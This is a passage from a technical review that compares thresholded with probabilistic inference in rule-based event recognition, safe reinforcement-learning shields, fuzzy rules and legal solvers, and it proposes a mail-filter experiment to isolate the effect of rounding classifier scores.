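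| Activity | Smooth noise | Intermediate noise |
|---|---|---|
| meeting | probabilistic better | probabilistic better, by a wider margin |
| moving together | probabilistic better | equally bad |
| fighting | probabilistic better | probabilistic better at some levels, equally bad at high ones |
| leaving an object | no difference | crisp slightly better at low levels, equally bad at high ones |

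The results under strong noise were much like those under intermediate noise.

### Repeated weak evidence

The probabilistic version did well under smooth noise because it can add up weak evidence. In the paper's example, Mike is walking with probability 0.70 in the first frame and Sarah with probability 0.46. The probability that they are moving together is 0.70 × 0.46 = 0.322, and it stays there until there is new evidence. In frame 21, they score 0.69 and 0.58, which gives a second reason with probability 0.400. The probability that at least one of the two reasons holds is

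**1 − (1 − 0.322)(1 − 0.400) = 0.593**

Further sightings raise the probability that the activity is under way to about 0.8 by frame 41. Evidence that the activity has ended accumulates in the same way. If Sarah then appears to walk away with probability 0.32, the probability of the activity drops to 0.8 × (1 − 0.32) = 0.544, and a second such sighting would lower it to 0.37.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the crisp version would also detect this activity after frame 21, because both scores are then high enough. But it would delete each score of 0.32, however many there were, and so would miss that Sarah had left. If every walking score were 0.45, the crisp version would never detect the activity, while the probabilistic version would give it a probability above 0.5 at the fourth sighting.

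This calculation treats every sighting as independent evidence, which is doubtful for video. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a detector that mistakes a shadow for a person will probably do so again in the next frame. If a false activity scores only 0.1 per frame, its combined probability passes 0.5 after seven frames. Skarlatidis and colleagues warn of this danger for one variant of their rules, though it didn't arise in their videos. They also drew their noise at random, which suits a method that assumes independence.

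The mail filter classifies each message once, so repetition doesn't help it unless it collects evidence of consent over several emails. Even then, a sentence quoted in ten replies is only one piece of evidence.

### Many uncertain conditions

Intermediate noise removed the advantage for "moving together" because the rule then multiplies six probabilities, two each for walking, position and orientation. If all six are 0.8, their product is 0.262. The crisp version accepts all six facts and detects the activity immediately, while the probabilistic version needs three such sightings to pass 0.5, or 15 if all six probabilities are 0.6. Fights are often too short for repeated sightings to accumulate, and a person leaves an object only once.

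Skarlatidis and colleagues conclude that the probabilistic version is better when an activity can start repeatedly and depends on few uncertain conditions. They expect the crisp version to do better when the activity starts only once and depends on many uncertain conditions, which is closer to the case of a single message with five uncertain predicates.

However, the results are hard to apply to a real classifier because of how the noise was added. Under smooth and intermediate noise, every low score belonged to a fact from the original annotation, so the crisp version was nearly always deleting true facts. Lowering its cut-off helped, and a cut-off of zero would have restored the original data. The scores were also far from calibrated, since facts that scored 0.3 were nearly always true. If the scores were calibrated and the facts were independent, an activity with a probability of 0.262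 would usually not be happening, and the probabilistic version would be right not to report it.

Only strong noise included false facts. A single false sighting could then start an activity in the crisp version and produce a long series of errors, while the probabilistic version needed several false sightings to start one. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 made the crisp version wrongly detect many cases of "moving together". The probabilistic version changed little between cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 because most of its probabilities were outside that range.

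They also used the same cut-off for the crisp version's facts and the probabilistic version's conclusions, although the best values may differ. Lowering only the cut-off for conclusions might have let the probabilistic version detect some of the activities with many conditions that it missed.

### Uncertain rules instead of uncertain facts

Skarlatidis, Paliouras and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Event Calculus for Event Recognition*, used the same videos for a version in Markov logic. In this version the facts are either true or false, and the uncertainty is in the rules, whose weights the system learns from labelled videos. The table gives F1 scores at a cut-off of 0.5. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and a perfect score is 1.

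| Version | Moving together | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp rules | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Weights on the rules that start and end activities | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| The same, but activities can also fade with time | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Weights on all rules | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Statistical model without written rules | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The 0.41 comes from a mismatch between the rules and the labels. Under the rules, a meeting continues when two people walk off together, but the annotators had marked it as over at that point. The system couldn't change how long activities last, so it learned very low weights for the rules that start a meeting and missed most meetings. The same version scored 0.76 on meetings with a different training method and a search for the most probable overall sequence of events. With those changes, the version with weights on all rules fell to 0.42.

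These results don't show whether a system should keep its classifiers' scores, because none of the versions received those scores. The weighted versions also learned from labelled videos while the crisp rules did not, so training may explain the improvement.

The paper's other experiment is better evidence for written rules than for probabilities. When the researchers deleted random stretches of 20 frames from the test videos, the statistical model's score for "moving together" fell from 0.80 to 0.53, while the best weighted version's score fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. The researchers left out the crisp version because they expected missing frames to affect it less.

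"Noise" can also mean wrong labels in the training data. Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream*, trained a network to recognise sounds using labels for sequences of sounds. Making 20% of the labels wrong barely reduced its performance, but higher shares made training unreliable. This experiment concerns learning from wrong labels, so a designer can't use it to decide whether to round the scores of a finished classifier.

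### Probabilistic shields for learning agents

The choice between rounding and keeping scores also arises for agents that learn by acting. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, compare two kinds of shield. A deterministic shield rounds the sensor readings and rejects any action that the rules then classify as unsafe. Their probabilistic shield uses ProbLog to calculate each action's chance of being safe, and makes the safer actions more likely:

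**new probability = old probability × chance that the action is safe / average chance of a safe action**

The average is weighted by how often the agent chooses each action. In one of their examples, a ghost is to the left with probability 0.8 and to the right with probability 0.1. The two shields would change the agent's choices like this:

| | No shield | Probabilistic shield | Deterministic shield |
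|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| go left | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 |
| go right | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| chance of a safe step | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The deterministic shield discards the scores, but it is safer here because it never lets the agent go left. Keeping the scores therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent safer.

The experiments used three environments: collecting stars among fixed fires, the same task with moving ghosts, and driving a car round a track. Each environment had two configurations. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, and the researchers repeated every run with five random seeds. The noisy sensors were neural networks with accuracy above 99%.

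Yang and colleagues report 24.5% fewer violations with their method than with the deterministic shield under noisy sensors, and 25.7% fewer under perfect sensors. With perfect sensors, every reading is 0 or 1, so rounding changes nothing. Because the advantage is just as large in that case, it can't be credited to keeping the scores unrounded.

The results for each configuration make this clearer. They count violations over the whole of training, on a scale from 0 to 1:

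| Configuration | Deterministic, perfect sensors | Probabilistic, perfect sensors | Deterministic, noisy sensors | Probabilistic, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
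| Average | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

The reported percentages seem to be differences on this scale. Relative to the deterministic shield, the reduction is about 41% with either kind of sensor. The deterministic shield's average didn't get worse when noisy sensors replaced perfect ones, so these results don't support the paper's claim that rounding harms safety. The sensors were so accurate that rounding their outputs discarded little information about uncertainty.

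Excluding Car Racing, the average gap is 0.07 with perfect sensors and 0.10 with noisy ones. That might be a small benefit from keeping the scores, but five seeds are too few to tell.

Much of the probabilistic method's advantage probably comes from training. A deterministic shield rejects unsafe actions without passing that information to the learner, so the learner's updates treat the safe actions as its own choices. The probabilistic method learns through the shield and adds a penalty for tending towards unsafe actions. Removing the penalty but keeping the shield and its scores raised average violations under noisy sensors from 0.33 to 0.49, most of the way to the deterministic shield's 0.55. The researchers had also tuned the penalty's strength separately for each configuration to minimise violations, while the deterministic shield had no such setting.

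Car Racing accounts for most of the gap. Its sensors detect grass beside the car but not the car's momentum, so following them strictly can be a mistake. With perfect sensors, there were more violations in Car Racing with the deterministic shield than with no shield.

### The cost of looking ahead

A shield that checks only the next step can let an agent into a situation with no safe way out. In the Pacman environment, Yang and colleagues measured what it costs to look further ahead:

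| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | not reported |

If 27.39 seconds is the time for one decision, 600,000 steps would take about 190 days, which would explain the missing result.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the large circuit by learning long-term safety from experience. The agent chooses between "options", behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. The ordinary shield calculates the probability that each step is safe, and a separate model multiplies these probabilities to learn how likely the whole option is to stay safe.

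Experiments in a simulated city compared option shielding with one-step probabilistic shielding, using ten seeds. On a map where the agent sometimes had to repeat its last move, agents with option shielding committed 75% fewer violations than agents with one-step shielding when the safety model learned during training, and 98% fewer when it was trained beforehand. On a larger map, agents with one-step shielding committed few violations but never learned to reach the goal.

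These experiments assume correct rules and noise-free sensors, so they don't test the effect of rounding either. Multiplying the steps' probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent once the route is known. A sensor that misses a pedestrian at one step will often miss the same one at the next, so noisy sensors could make the learned probabilities wrong.

### Recent tests on rules

*A Fuzzy Rule-based Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Pipe Severity Prediction in Sewer Networks* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of thresholding. Its system predicts degrees between 0 and 1 as inputs to fuzzy rules that grade the severity of a pipe's condition. The researchers either passed these degrees to the rules unchanged or thresholded them at one of nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. The unchanged degrees gave a macro F1 score (the average F1 over the grades) of 0.5309 with the best fuzzy logics,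 and the best threshold, 0.5, gave 0.5276.

The difference of 0.0033 is tiny, and it comes from the validation data that the researchers used to choose between the settings. It also concerns fuzzy degrees rather than probabilities. Still, it suggests that a designer who chooses a good cut-off may lose very little.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of thresholding on reasoning with legal, policy or deontic rules, although one may exist in this scattered literature. Wang and colleagues varied whether a language model or a solver draws the conclusion, but didn't compare a solver given rounded facts with one given probabilities. Chen and colleagues didn't test a version of ShieldAgent that keeps the predicates' scores.

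Other legal reasoning systems also pass definite facts to a solver. *LexGuard*, described in *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), matches each fact to a legal element, such as conduct, harm or an exception, and the solver Z3 checks whether a statute applies. If agents for the prosecution and the defence propose conflicting facts, the solver identifies the conflict. A doubtful fact that neither side disputes would presumably enter the solver as certain. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a drug case in which the solver uses the weight of the drugs, 10 grams, to find the sentencing band. If a model misread the weight, the solver could prove that the wrong band applies.

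### A test that would isolate the effect

A decisive test would run the classifiers once, store their scores, and give the same scores to every method of inference. It could use the mail filter:

1. Label every predicate in a large set of real messages, and apply the rules to these labels to get the correct verdicts.
2. Use half the messages to calibrate the scores and choose all the cut-offs, and the other half for the test.
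3. Compare cutting every predicate with cutting only the conclusion. Choose the cut-offs for both methods to minimise the same cost, for example with a wrong send nine times as bad as a wrong block.
4. Run both methods on the correct labels too. They should then give identical verdicts, as the two versions of the event calculus did, so any difference would reveal another cause.
5. Repeat the comparison with different depths, numbers of exceptions and amounts of correlation between errors.

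The tester would vary depth by using prohibitions that need one, three, five or ten predicates. Separately, they would split the same prohibition into more rules without adding predicates, which should make no difference if the reasoner is exact.

Varying the correlation matters because it can reverse the result. Suppose a prohibition needs five predicates, each with a calibrated score of 0.8. Early cutting at 0.5 always gives "forbidden". If the program assumes independence, late cutting gives 0.8⁵ = 0.33 and so "not forbidden". Their error rates would be:

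| How the five predicates are related | Early cutting wrong | Late cutting wrong |
|---|---|---|
| independent | 67% | 33% |
| always all true or all false | 20% | 80% |

A test with only one level of correlation could therefore favour either method. To change the correlation between real classifiers' errors, the tester can shuffle each predicate's scores among messages with the same correct label for that predicate. This keeps each classifier's error rates and calibration but removes the correlation between errors on different predicates. The predicates may still be related, for example because messages about health usually identify someone, so the tester would also need simulated cases with independent predicates.

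Exceptions reverse the effect of an error, so the test should include rule sets with no exception, one exception, and an exception to the exception, and should count missed and wrongful prohibitions separately. A further comparison could use lasting statuses, such as stored consent, because repeated evidence made a large difference in the surveillance videos.

Only messages on which crisp and probabilistic inference disagree help show which is better. If one method is right in 60% of the disagreements, the tester needs about 200 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the methods disagree on 4% of messages, the tester needs about 5,000 test messages, which takes 25,000 labels if each message is labeled for five predicates. The tester can reuse the same labels and scores for every rule set that uses those predicates, so testing more rules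 takes only computing time.
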